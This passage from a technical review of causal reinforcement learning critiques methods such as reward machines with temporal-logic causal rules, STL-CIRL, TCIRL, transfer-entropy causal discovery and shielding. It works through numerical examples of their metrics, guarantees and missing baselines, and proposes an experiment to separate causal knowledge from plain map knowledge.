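The only baseline was QRM with the same reward machine but no rules. Averaged over 20 runs, the learner with the rules converged faster in all four grids, and in the four-door task it also earned much more reward. The paper shows learning curves but gives no speed-up factors. The curves' vertical axis, "reward per step", goes up to 100 in a task where the largest reward is 1, so the numbers must be on a different scale that the paper doesn't explain.

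Reward per step can also exaggerate the benefit of stopping early. Suppose half the episodes succeed after 10 steps, and the other half enter a dead branch at step 5 and run to a limit of 200 steps. The average reward per step is 0.5 / 105, or about 0.005. If the failed episodes end at step 5 instead, it rises to 0.5 / 7.5, or about 0.067, with the same policy. Curves from training episodes would include this effect, but the paper doesn't state whether its curves come from them. The time at which a curve levels off is a better guide than its height.

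All four grids also contain a place that the agent can't leave, or can't leave in time to finish the task, and such traps suit the method. In the door tasks, a designer could get much of the same saving without any logic by ending the episode whenever the agent is trapped. The experiments don't include that baseline.

Besides the two rules in the table, the diagram for the 17 × 9 office contains a third that may be false. This rule, c → XXXX k₂, requires the agent to be at key k₂ exactly four steps after passing door c, so an agent that takes a detour would break it. The rule probably had no effect, because the other two already reduce the possible return to 0 at door b. If door c lies behind door b, as the order of the task suggests, the episode ends before the agent reaches door c.

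### Splitting a task between agents

*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* applies the method to teams whose only reward is a 1 for completing the task. Returns therefore can't be negative, so the learner stops as soon as the highest possible return is 0, and a penalty of −1 is enough.

The paper also uses the rules to decide whether agents can train separately. In its main example, a building is flooding. Agent 1 must close a pipe and unlock a door, and agent 2 must go through the door and start a generator. The team fails if agent 2 starts the generator before agent 1 closes the pipe, but agent 2 can't tell whether the pipe is closed.

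Each agent gets its own reward machine, which reads only the events that agent can detect. An earlier method allows this split only if the individual machines together always give the same result as the team's machine. The results differ for the sequence "door, generator, pipe", where both agents complete their own tasks but the team fails. But on this map, a one-way ramp prevents agent 1 from returning to the pipe after unlocking the door. The rule "never the pipe after the door" excludes this sequence, so the split passes the relaxed test. If each agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, the team succeeds at least 90 percent of the time.

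Over 50 runs, the separately trained agents converged in about a tenth of the steps that a single central controller needed. The rules also helped the central controller, so not all of the gain came from splitting the task.

### Redundant rules

Causal rules that don't help could slow the learner down because they multiply the number of machine states. Corazza and colleagues tested this by adding a redundant causal DFA without a rejecting sink, which made the machine five times larger. In the coffee-or-soda task, the learner still converged as fast as it did without the DFA.

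QRM makes this result likely because it uses replays to learn nearly the same values for all five copies of each state at the same time. The redundant rules add computation but don't require more experience. A learner that updated only its current machine state would divide its experience among the copies it visited, and might learn more slowly.

The paper calls this a test of robustness and says it would be useful for the method to withstand mistaken or even malicious rules. But a redundant rule is still true. The experiments never deliberately include a false rule, and the theorem doesn't cover false rules.

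### A false rule that hides the reward

Suppose the designer of the coffee-or-soda task mixes up the two drinks and writes c → ¬o W f instead of s → ¬o W f, where c stands for picking up coffee. The method then gets both drinks wrong, even though the rule about the flower pot is still correct.

| Drink | Average reward for the best possible continuation | Return allowed by the rules | What the learner does |
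|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.91 | 0 | Ends the episode at the coffee machine |
| Soda | 0 | 0 to 1 | Keeps exploring behind the one-way door |

The agent can earn a reward only by delivering coffee, and the learner stops every attempt before the agent can reach the office. However long it trains, the learner never receives a reward, so it has no basis for preferring any policy. As in the example of the farmer and the cheap tree, it also never observes the evidence that would disprove the rule.

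The mistake would be easier to notice if the designer had added the false coffee rule to the correct soda rule. The highest possible return from the initial state would then be 0, so the method would make that state terminal and training would end before the first move.

Other false rules do no harm, because a false rule changes the result only if it blocks a route that is better than the ones it leaves open. For example, if the agent could squeeze past the pot 1 percent of the time and otherwise got stuck, the soda rule would be false, but the soda would be worth at most 0.01 and coffee would still be the better choice.

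A false rule can also penalize the agent for succeeding, without ending the episode. Suppose the office has two entrances with separate labels. The rules wrongly forbid the front entrance after coffee and allow the back one, which is bricked up. The coffee states still have a possible return of 1, so the episode continues. When the agent delivers coffee through the front entrance, it gets −3 instead of 1 and learns to avoid the only usable entrance.

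This error can at least be detected, because the agent never receives the penalty on a real step if the rules are true. A single penalty therefore proves that a rule is false. The published algorithm doesn't check for this, but a program easily could. To detect rules that end episodes too soon, the learner could ignore the early stops in, say, one episode out of 20. In the coffee task, one delivery in such an episode would disprove the rule.

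In the team task, if a rule is false, both agents can earn their full individual rewards even though the team fails. For example, if agent 1 could in fact climb back up the ramp, it might unlock the door first and close the pipe later, while agent 2 started the generator in between.

*Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, lets a user give advice about the reward function as a set of DFAs. The method is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy even if the DFAs are incomplete or incorrect. But that advice concerns the reward function, which the learner is also inferring. A similar guarantee for rules about the environment would require the learner to keep testing the rules it uses.

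## Learning causal rules while learning the task

If a designer supplies a false causal rule, the methods that end episodes early may prevent the agent from ever observing the evidence against it. The agent can instead learn the rules from its own experience. In 2025, Partovi Aria and Xu attempted this with STL-CIRL, which revises a causal rule after every episode while the agent learns its policy. The rules are STL formulas, so they can include amounts and deadlines.

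### Scoring a possible cause

A rule in STL-CIRL has the form

do(φ_c) ⇝ φ_e,

where φ_c is the cause and φ_e the effect. The word "do" comes from the theory of causal inference. It means that somebody forces the cause to hold instead of waiting for it to happen. The rule is true if forcing the cause always produces the effect (sufficiency) and the effect never occurs otherwise (necessity).

Few rules would pass such a strict test on real data, so the learner uses three scores based on robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula:

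- Sufficiency, S, is the average robustness of the effect on trajectories where the cause holds.
- Necessity, N, is minus the average robustness of the effect on trajectories where the cause doesn't hold. It is high if the effect clearly fails without the cause.
- Existence, E, is the average of e^(−(ρ − ρ*)), where ρ is the robustness of the cause on a trajectory and ρ* its robustness on a reference trajectory. It is low if the cause holds by a wide margin.

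The learner looks for the cause that maximises

J = −E + λ_S S + λ_N N,

where λ_S and λ_N are weights.

Suppose the effect is that a machine stays below 80 degrees, and the possible cause is that its heater's power stays below a threshold c. Four simulated runs use 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilowatts and peak at 74, 79, 83 and 88 degrees. The effect's margins, 80 minus each peak, are 6, 1, −3 and −8 degrees.

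| Threshold c | S | N | S + N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | 6.0 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2.5 kW | 3.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 3.5 kW | 1.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

The correct threshold is 2.5, since the machine stays cool in exactly the runs below it, but it has the lowest total. E is the same for all three thresholds, and no positive weights give 2.5 the highest total. This is because S and N average the margins, so a threshold can score well by isolating one extreme run. The paper's pseudocode takes exponentials of the necessity and existence averages, which changes the ranking and allows 2.5 to score highest, but only with suitable weights.

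### Searching for causes among failures

STL-CIRL starts with a candidate cause and repeats these steps:

1. The agent runs an episode of Q-learning on the τ-MDP, whose states are short windows of history, with Aksaray and colleagues' exponential rewards.
2. If the episode violates the effect formula, the learner stores it as a counterexample.
3. For each counterexample, the learner simulates what would have happened if somebody had forced the cause to hold or to fail. It can also find more counterexamples by changing one state variable slightly and simulating from there.
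4. It calculates S, N and E from the simulated runs and uses Bayesian optimisation to choose new parameters for the cause.

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each score takes a lot of computation. It fits a smooth curve to the scores found so far, estimates how uncertain the curve is at each setting, and next tries a setting where the predicted score or the uncertainty is high.

The third step needs a simulator that can start from an altered state. An agent with such a simulator could also use it to practise the task, so a fair comparison would count the simulated steps. In the gene-editing test described below, the state has seven variables, and raising and lowering each one takes 14 extra runs. The published learning curves plot reward against the number of episodes, and that number probably excludes these runs.

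Partovi Aria and Xu also give a theorem with three guarantees, but it assumes that the agent visits every state-action pair often enough. These tasks are hard in large part because some states are rarely reached, so the theorem doesn't show that causal rules help with exploration.

The guarantees themselves are weak. The first limits the error in the value estimates after K episodes to

r_max / (1 − γ)² × √(2 log(2/δ) / K),

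with probability at least 1 − δ, where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and 17,500 episodes, about as many as in the longer experiment, the limit is 205 r_max. The true values lie between −100 r_max and 100 r_max, so an estimate in that range can't be wrong by more than 200 r_max anyway.

The second guarantee is that the learned cause's score J approaches the best possible score. As the heater example shows, the formula with the best score may not be the true cause.

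The third is that the agent's success rate approaches that of the best policy. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of repeated trials is likely to stray from the true probability. But the proof uses the best policy's success probability for every episode, which would be correct only if the agent had followed that policy from the start.

### Gene edits and traffic lights

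The first test takes place in a 5-by-5 grid. The agent can change position or modify one of four genes, and the state includes its position, which genes are mutated and a disease level from 0 to 100. If genes 1, 2 and 4 are mutated and gene 3 is normal, modifying genes 1, 2 and 4 in successive time windows brings the disease level to zero.

In the second test, the agent controls the traffic lights at a 3-by-3 grid of intersections. The rule is that if an intersection has a long queue, slow traffic and a high flow of arriving vehicles, its light turns green within a fixed time.

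STL-CIRL outperformed standard Q-learning and a counterfactual baseline in both tests. The results appear only as learning curves, without final scores, a speed-up factor or the number of runs. The counterfactual baseline adds the reward from an imagined nearby state to each update. This bonus isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best and may have worsened the baseline's results.

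A more basic problem with the traffic rule is that it describes what a good controller should do, not how traffic behaves, because the agent decides when the light turns green. Forcing a queue to form and checking whether the light changes would test the agent's policy. A causal rule about traffic would be, for example, that a green light shortens the queue.

### Rules about networks

In *Inferring Causal Graph Temporal Logic Formulas to Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Partovi Aria and Xu extend the method to networks. GTL-CIRL uses graph temporal logic, which adds an operator for neighbours. The formula

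∃ᴺ(○_ρ) φ

is true at a node if at least N of its neighbours satisfy φ, counting only those connected by an edge with property ρ. The rest of the learning loop is almost unchanged. A designer supplies a template for the cause, and the optimiser fills in numbers such as thresholds and time limits. It doesn't work out which genes or which neighbours matter.

One test uses a network of biological units, each with four genes. The agent must find a unit that has the right mutations and at least one neighbour in a supportive state. It must then modify gene 1 between steps 0 and 3, gene 2 between steps 3 and 6, and gene 4 between steps 6 and 9. The disease should disappear between steps 12 and 15. The formula also requires the original mutations to last through step 10. If a modification corrects a gene immediately, no agent can both modify the genes on schedule and preserve the mutations for that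 long.

The other test uses the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model of an electricity grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators and consumers connect. The agent controls the generators and can disconnect consumers to keep the voltage stable. The rule applies when the voltage is below 0.90 at a bus and at every neighbour connected to it by a line carrying power. Its effect is that generation is above zero at some point 1 to 5 steps later. As with the traffic lights, the agent controls this "effect", whereas a rule about the grid would state how extra generation changes the voltage.

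GTL-CIRL had better success curves than the baselines in both networks. However, the standard baseline was Q-learning with only the environment's own rewards, so the gain could come from GTL-CIRL's reward based on the logical formula, from the window of history or from the learned cause. In Aksaray and colleagues' patrol test, a robustness-based reward had already raised the success rate without any causal rules. The experiments don't include a learner with GTL-CIRL's reward and a fixed formula, which would help to separate these explanations.

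### Finding rules in recorded data

A program can also look for causal rules before any agent starts learning. *A Logic-Based Approach to Causal Discovery* (Baharisangari, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds causal diagrams from recorded measurements. The nodes are STL formulas, so a rule can state how long a cause must last. In the paper's main example, a patient's fever stops after they have taken a drug for four days in a row.

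The method first looks for time intervals in which pairs of measurements have a strong statistical relationship. For each interval and each variable, it finds an STL formula that separates recordings of desired behaviour from those of undesired behaviour. It then compares pairs of formulas about different variables, but only if the possible cause is settled before the possible effect.

The comparison uses transfer entropy, which measures how much the present value of Y helps to predict a later value of X when the present value of X is already known:

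TE(Y → X) = Σ p(x′, x, y) log [ p(x′ | x, y) / p(x′ | x) ],

where x′ is the later value of X. Suppose Y is a series of coin tosses and X repeats each toss one step later. Knowing Y makes the next value of X completely predictable, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit. Knowing X doesn't help to predict the next toss, so in the other direction it is 0. The program divides each value by the joint entropy of the two formulas and draws the arrow in the direction with the larger total.

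Transfer entropy can be high between two variables that share a cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose the coin tosses are hidden, Y repeats each toss one step later, and X repeats it two steps later. The next value of X always equals the present value of Y, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is again 1 bit, although changing Y would have no effect on X. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because both result from a drop in air pressure.

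Transfer entropy can be calculated without assuming causal sufficiency, which means that no hidden common causes exist, so Baharisangari and colleagues write that their method doesn't rely on this assumption. But interpreting the result as causal still requires some way to exclude hidden common causes. Even a measured common cause can mislead the method, because it compares only two variables at a time.

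They tested the method on simulated data about the drug and on real sensor data from a car, which covered vehicle speed, engine speed, accelerator position and throttle position. The table gives the percentage of causal links with the correct direction.

| Data | STL formulas | Symbolic transfer entropy | Granger causality | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and fever, 1 link | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
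| Car sensors, 6 links | 83% | 50% | 50% | no links found |

In the drug test, only the new method also found that the patient must take the drug for four days. But the datasets are very small, with 18 recordings of 25 steps for the drug and about a dozen recordings at most for the car. The pseudocode draws an arrow between every pair of variables, so the accuracy figures measure only whether the arrows point the right way. Tossing a coin to choose the direction of each of the six arrows in the car example would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time.

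The timing of the car rules is less convincing than their direction. The accelerator affects the throttle, which affects the engine, which affects the car's speed, so the delay before the speed changes should be shorter for conditions later in the chain. In the learned rules it gets longer, from about 150 steps after the accelerator condition to 540 after the throttle condition and 2,600 after the engine condition. Baharisangari and colleagues say that finding the true formulas would take more data and more extensive experiments.

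These diagrams also can't simply replace the hand-written ones in Paliwal and colleagues' learner, because the discovered links are probabilistic and the learner assumes that a cause always produces its effect. If a designer treated a link that usually holds as one that always holds, the learner could end episodes that would have succeeded.

*Counterfactually-Guided Causal Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Baharisangari, Paliwal and Xu, 2024) uses recorded data more simply, to estimate which sequence of actions is most likely to complete a task. In one example, a taxi must collect two travellers without knowing which of three airports each is at. The program estimates the probabilities from past data, such as 50, 35 and 15 percent for the first traveller. It then finds the sequence of airports most likely to complete the task and builds a reward machine that gives a bonus for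 following it. The method outperformed three baselines in a world with locked doors. It depends only on where the travellers usually are, not on why they are there, so a hidden common cause does no harm as long as the pattern stays the same.

### Learning a cause by triggering it

An agent can test a possible cause by making it happen. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) use such tests in TCIRL, a method described in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. It applies to environments whose behavior is permanently changed by a certain sequence of events. The agent knows neither the sequence nor whether the change has happened.

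One test adapts the gene-editing grid. In STL-CIRL's version, the state records which genes are mutated, but here the agent has to remember what it has done. Visiting gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order cures the patient, even with other visits in between. Before the cure, the symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. Afterwards, it falls by 1 with the same probability. Medicine lowers the symptoms by 5, but taking a second dose too soon ends the episode.

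The agent doesn't observe the cure directly, but it can recognise two kinds of evidence, called markers. A rise in symptoms can happen only before the cure, and a fall without medicine can happen only after it. TCIRL infers a DFA for the cause with the loop that JIRP uses for reward machines, but takes its counterexamples from markers instead of rewards. The first DFA never indicates a cure. Whenever a marker contradicts the current DFA, the learner looks for the smallest DFA that agrees with all the markers in the stored episodes. Once a DFA indicates a cure, it must keep indicating one.

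For example, the first spontaneous recovery might come after the agent has visited sites 1, 2, 1 and 4. A two-state DFA that predicts a cure after any visit to site 4 may fit this episode. If the agent then goes straight to site 4 and its symptoms keep rising, the learner must search for a larger DFA.

The second test is a road with three traffic lights, where triggering the cause does harm. At each step the agent either keeps the red light where it is or moves it to the next intersection. Alternating these actions three times in a row attracts extra traffic for the rest of the episode.

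Corazza and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps with 50 random seeds. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The table shows the average total reward per episode at the end of training.

| Method | Gene therapy | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCIRL | 83.6 | 64.2 |
| Q-learning, given the correct DFA | 83.7 | 64.3 |
| Neural network with the last four observations | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| Q-learning without a DFA | 32.0 | 21.2 |
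| Neural network with only the current observation | 10.6 | 29.3 |

TCIRL found the exact DFA for the gene sequence with every seed, after an average of 2.2 revisions. In the traffic test, it took an average of 4.6 revisions, and every final DFA was correct for all histories in which the episode was still running. Unlike the STL-CIRL and GTL-CIRL tests, these two tests included a learner that received the correct cause from the start. Comparison with that learner shows that the agent lost little reward by having to infer the cause.

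However, the traffic result doesn't show that the agent needs to track the cause. Corazza and colleagues found a fixed cycle of five actions that scores 63.2 and needs only the last four observations. The neural network had enough memory to do nearly as well as TCIRL but didn't learn to.

TCIRL must replay steps more carefully than CRM does, because the change that the DFA tracks affects the environment itself. In the gene test, a step taken before the cure misrepresents what happens after it. TCIRL can therefore replay a step only in DFA states on the same side of the change. With these replays, its final scores rose from 83.6 to 86.2 and from 64.2 to 66.6.

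TCIRL provably converges to a correct DFA and an optimal policy if the agent keeps exploring, the markers are reliable and episodes are long enough. The required length is at most |S|n², where |S| is the number of environment states and n is the number of states in the smallest correct DFA. For the gene grid, with about 2,500 environment states and five DFA states, this bound is 62,500 steps, but episodes of 100 steps were enough in practice. A similar argument applies to reward machines. In the coffee corridor, it lowers the episode length that JIRP needs for its guarantee from 12.6 million steps to at most 84.

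TCIRL doesn't use the learned cause to end episodes early, so it keeps collecting evidence that could correct a mistake. It handles only one permanent change, and someone must know the environment well enough to choose the markers. The method also depends on a causal rule being true, namely that symptoms never rise after the cure. If symptoms do rise after a spontaneous recovery in the same episode, no DFA that makes the cure permanent can fit both observations. Once the learner stores such an episode, the search fails and training stops with an error, so the designer at least knows that an assumption was wrong.

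## What the reported speed-ups show about causal knowledge

Paliwal et al. and Corazza et al. each compared a learner given rules about its environment with one given none. The learner with the rules had more correct information, so it could learn faster even if the rules had nothing to do with causes. Crediting the speed-up to causal knowledge would require evidence that causal rules help more than other true statements with the same content.

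### Watching the needle and pushing it

In Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, observing an event is different from bringing it about. Take the falling barometer again. Suppose the air pressure drops on 20 percent of days, the needle falls on exactly those days, and a storm always follows. Then

P(storm | needle falls) = 1, but P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.2,

where "do" means that somebody pushes the needle down whatever the pressure is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats an environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms. Pushing the needle overrides the mechanism that moves it and leaves the weather alone.

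A TL-CD rule doesn't capture this difference, because it only requires a pattern to hold on every trace the environment can produce. If the agent can only look at the barometer, the rule needle → X storm holds. Suppose the task is to fill a rain tank, which any storm will do. Paliwal and colleagues' learner could then count the reward as soon as the needle falls and be right every time, although the needle doesn't cause storms.

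If the agent is given an action that pushes the needle, some traces will contain a falling needle and no storm, so the rule will be false. A learner that kept the rule would reward the agent for pushing the needle, even though doing so leaves the tank empty.

A valid rule must therefore hold whatever the agent does. This is a causal requirement, but a limited one, because the rule doesn't have to hold after a change from outside, such as a technician resetting the barometer or a move to a building where the barometer is broken. The rule "a drop in pressure brings a storm" would still hold in both cases.

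Translation into an automaton also loses the direction of a causal rule. The farmer's rule s → G ¬X b allows exactly the same traces as "whenever the farmer buys a tree, the farmer hasn't sold the seed earlier", which runs from the purchase back to the sale, so both produce the same causal DFA.

We can test the published rules by asking what would happen if somebody forced the first event.

| Rule | If somebody forced the first event | What the rule reflects |
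|---|---|---|
| After the button, the light comes on | The light would still come on | A mechanism |
| After the flower pot, never the office | The agent would still be stuck | A mechanism |
| After key k₂, never exit e₂ | An agent that received the key outside the room could still use the exit | A one-way door in front of the key |
| After the soda, no office before the pot | An agent that received a soda near the office could deliver it | A one-way door and the pot's position |
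| The agent crosses exactly when the light is on | The agent would cross, because its policy is fixed | The agent's own policy |

The key and the soda work like the needle. Taking the key only shows that the agent has already gone through the door; it doesn't close the exit. As long as the map stays the same, these rules are as useful to the learner as rules about mechanisms.

In a fixed environment, the causal interpretation can't add to the speed-up. During training, the learner uses the diagram only to track an automaton and to decide when an episode ends and with what reward. If a designer wrote the same automaton and stopping conditions by hand, without mentioning causes, and the program used the same random numbers, the agent would take the same steps. The diagram is still convenient, because the designer can write a short rule and let a program work out its consequences.

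### The same pruning as dead-end detection

Other researchers describe such traps without causal vocabulary. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state from which the agent reaches an undesired ending whatever it does, perhaps after many more steps. If running out of time counts as an undesired ending, the room with the soda is a dead end. The method learns a second value function for this danger and uses it to limit how often the agent explores risky actions. The main result is a proof that this limit makes any exploration policy meet a safety condition called security.

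*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses two undiscounted value functions, one based on a reward of +1 for recovery and the other on a reward of −1 for death. In a true dead end, the best achievable values are 0 and −1 respectively, so the program flags states whose values cross set thresholds. In a small test grid, incomplete training caused a false alarm and some missed dead ends.

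Corazza and colleagues' check that the highest possible return is 0 has much in common with the recovery value. The difference is that a learned detector needs experience of bad endings, while a rule that somebody already knows works from the first episode. This is a real advantage of rules, but a plain statement such as "this room has no way out" has it too.

### Advice that the agent can ignore

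*Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) uses LTL formulas as advice, such as "get the key and then go to the door" or "avoid nails and holes". When choosing which unfamiliar action to try next, the learner, a version of R-Max, prefers actions that seem to help satisfy the advice and avoids those that seem to violate it. If it runs out of recommended actions, it tries the others anyway.

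The tests used ten random maps, each with four rooms of 25 × 25 cells. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors wasn't enough, because the agent kept falling into holes. Advice to avoid nails and holes worked better, and combining the two kinds of advice worked best.

On a simpler map, Toro Icarte and colleagues deliberately advised the agent to step on every nail. It started badly but recovered. They prove that, in deterministic environments, the learner finds an optimal policy with enough steps whatever the advice, because it eventually tries every action it can reach. When advised to fetch the key, the agent found a decent policy sooner than ordinary R-Max but took longer to find the best one. The advised agent also had estimates of its distance to every object, which ordinary R-Max lacked, so the formulas may not account for all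 of the speed-up.

### Shields that block the action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents a method for blocking unsafe actions before the agent can take them. The designer supplies one automaton for the safety rule and another, the abstraction, that accepts every trace the environment can produce. The abstraction therefore does the same job as the causal DFA. A program combines the safety automaton with the abstraction and blocks every action after which the environment could force a violation.

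In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. If the environment behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, the combined automaton enters a special state, which shows that the abstraction was wrong.

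Shielded agents tended to learn faster in a driving simulation, the water tank and two grids. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but didn't change the agent's performance. In the grids, each correction updated at least two action values instead of one, which may explain part of the gain there.

A shield can save more steps than early stopping because it keeps the agent from ever entering the dead branch. Suppose again that episodes last 200 steps and the dead branch begins at step 20. The table shows how many steps the agent takes for each episode that can still succeed, before it has learned to avoid the branch.

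| Episodes that would enter the dead branch | No rules | Early stopping | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 222 | 202 | 200 |
| 50% | 400 | 220 | 200 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 380 | 200 |

However, the shield requires knowledge of which action leads into the branch, while early stopping requires only a label once the agent is inside it.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, ran the kind of comparison that the causal studies need. They supplied the same partial model of the environment either as information about which states the agent might be in or as a shield. Both forms sped up learning, but the shield helped more. More frequent rewards also made early learning faster but sometimes worsened the final policy.

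The shield helped more in some tasks than in others. In a maze with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with it. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, the shield raised the success rate of an agent moving at random from about 1 percent to about 8 percent, but barely improved the trained agent. The shield seldom blocked a move in that task, and the moves it did block would rarely have led to a collision.

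### Missing comparisons

Neither Paliwal and colleagues nor Corazza and colleagues tested giving the same facts to another learner, either as a list of forbidden moves or as a potential for reward shaping.

Paliwal and colleagues' pseudocode updates only the current task state's estimate after each step. A baseline with CRM's full replays might narrow the gap between learners with and without rules.

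The lack of tests with false rules is more serious. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a program that chooses experiments to learn how variables affect each other. The paper considers an assumed causal graph with one arrow too many. With enough experiments on the supposed cause, the learner can correct for the extra arrow by giving that input almost no weight. Early stopping can prevent the experiments needed for this correction.

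The grids in these two papers were also small, with at most 625 cells. Paliwal and colleagues leave large environments, continuous control and noise to future work.

None of the studies described here is a replication by an independent group. Daniel Neider and Zhe Xu co-authored both papers. Even the closest alternatives come from connected researchers, since Ufuk Topcu co-authored both shielding papers and the one by Paliwal and colleagues. Corazza and colleagues have published their code, which an outside group could use as a starting point for a replication.

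### Evidence from other causal learners

Méndez-Molina, Morales and Sucar (2022), in *Causal Discovery and Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that learns its own causal models. In the task, a robot must fetch coffee for a user and take an umbrella in case it rains. For each action, the agent learns a graph of how the current facts affect the next ones and the reward. It alternates between 30 episodes of ordinary Q-learning and 30 in which the graphs override its choice when an action has more than a 70 percent chance of an immediate positive reward.

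When exploration decreased quickly or at a medium rate, the agent learned the task in fewer episodes on average than Q-learning over ten trials. When it explored only 10 percent of the time from the start, it learned incorrect graphs and took bad actions by following them. At 90 percent exploration, it had learned all the graphs correctly by episode 200, but its random moves kept it from learning the best policy.

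Q-learning was the only baseline. The robot also received a small reward for each subgoal, so knowing which action brings an immediate reward was nearly enough to solve the task. An ordinary non-causal predictive model might have worked just as well.

More recent results are mixed. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (2025) trained a simulated robot to choose actions such as explaining or comforting. Guidance from a causal graph sped up training. But when the guided agents kept following the graph during testing, plain reinforcement learning achieved the highest returns, and the guided agents had more episodes with returns below 50. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because they could stop following their advice as they learned.

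In *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing either of two causal components made learning less efficient. One component generates extra training data, and the other favours actions with a strong influence on the reward. Removing either one also removes its extra data or exploration bonus, so the results don't isolate the effect of the causal content. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), a learner given the true causal graph performed best. That comparison measures how much errors in the graph reduce performance, but it doesn't compare causal information with other kinds.

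Causal reasoning has a clearer role when an agent learns from someone else's records rather than by exploring. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that also introduces 11 benchmark environments, reports a 65 percent higher reward for one of its algorithms when hidden common causes distort the recorded data.

Records can guide exploration too. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes a 2017 method by Zhang and Bareinboim that calculates upper and lower bounds on an action's effect when the data can't determine it exactly. For example, suppose doctors gave treatment A to 60 percent of patients and treatment B to the rest, and 80 percent of those given A recovered, compared with 20 percent of those given B. The doctors may have given B to the sickest patients, so the recovery rates don't reveal which treatment is better.

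| Treatment | Recovery rate in the records | Lowest possible rate if everyone received it | Highest possible rate if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 48% + 40% = 88% |
| B | 20% | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 8% + 60% = 68% |

If the agent tries A and establishes a recovery rate of 75 percent, it can rule out B without trying it. The distinction between observing and intervening matters here, because an agent that treated the 20 percent as B's true recovery rate might reject B when B was better. The experiments with causal diagrams don't test this ability, because their agents choose their own actions and don't learn from anyone else's records.

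There is also little evidence from outside simulations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports no known real-world deployment in which an agent used a causal graph to learn more efficiently while acting.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The coffee-or-soda map would be enough for a first test. All the learners would use the same reward machine, replays and starting estimates.

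| Learner | Extra knowledge | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | How much do the rules help at all? |
| Early stopping | The rules about the soda and the pot | Does the published speed-up appear? |
| Shield | The same facts, as forbidden moves | Is blocking better than stopping? |
| Shaping | The same facts, as a potential | Is guidance enough? |
| Random stopping | None, but as many early endings | Do shorter episodes help by themselves? |
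| False rule | The coffee rule in place of the soda rule | How much does a mistake cost? |

The researchers would count every step in the environment and test each policy in separate, full-length episodes, so that early stopping couldn't inflate the scores.

Testing the causal content itself would require changing the map. One group of learners would receive the rule "after the soda, no office before the pot". Another would receive the facts behind the rule: where the soda is, which way the door opens and that the pot traps the agent. On the original map, both groups could rule out the soda, so they should learn about equally fast.

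Then the researchers would move the soda to the office's side of the door and tell both groups only its new position. The first group's rule would now be false, and learners that kept it would end every episode at the soda and settle for coffee, which earns 0.91 on average. The second group could work out that the soda is now deliverable and earn 1. Making the coffee bad half the time would lower its average to 0.55 and make the difference easier to detect. A third group, with a plain map and no causal diagram, should also receive the soda's new position. If it adapted as quickly as the second group, the advantage would come from having an accurate, up-to-date map, and the causal diagram would still have added nothing.
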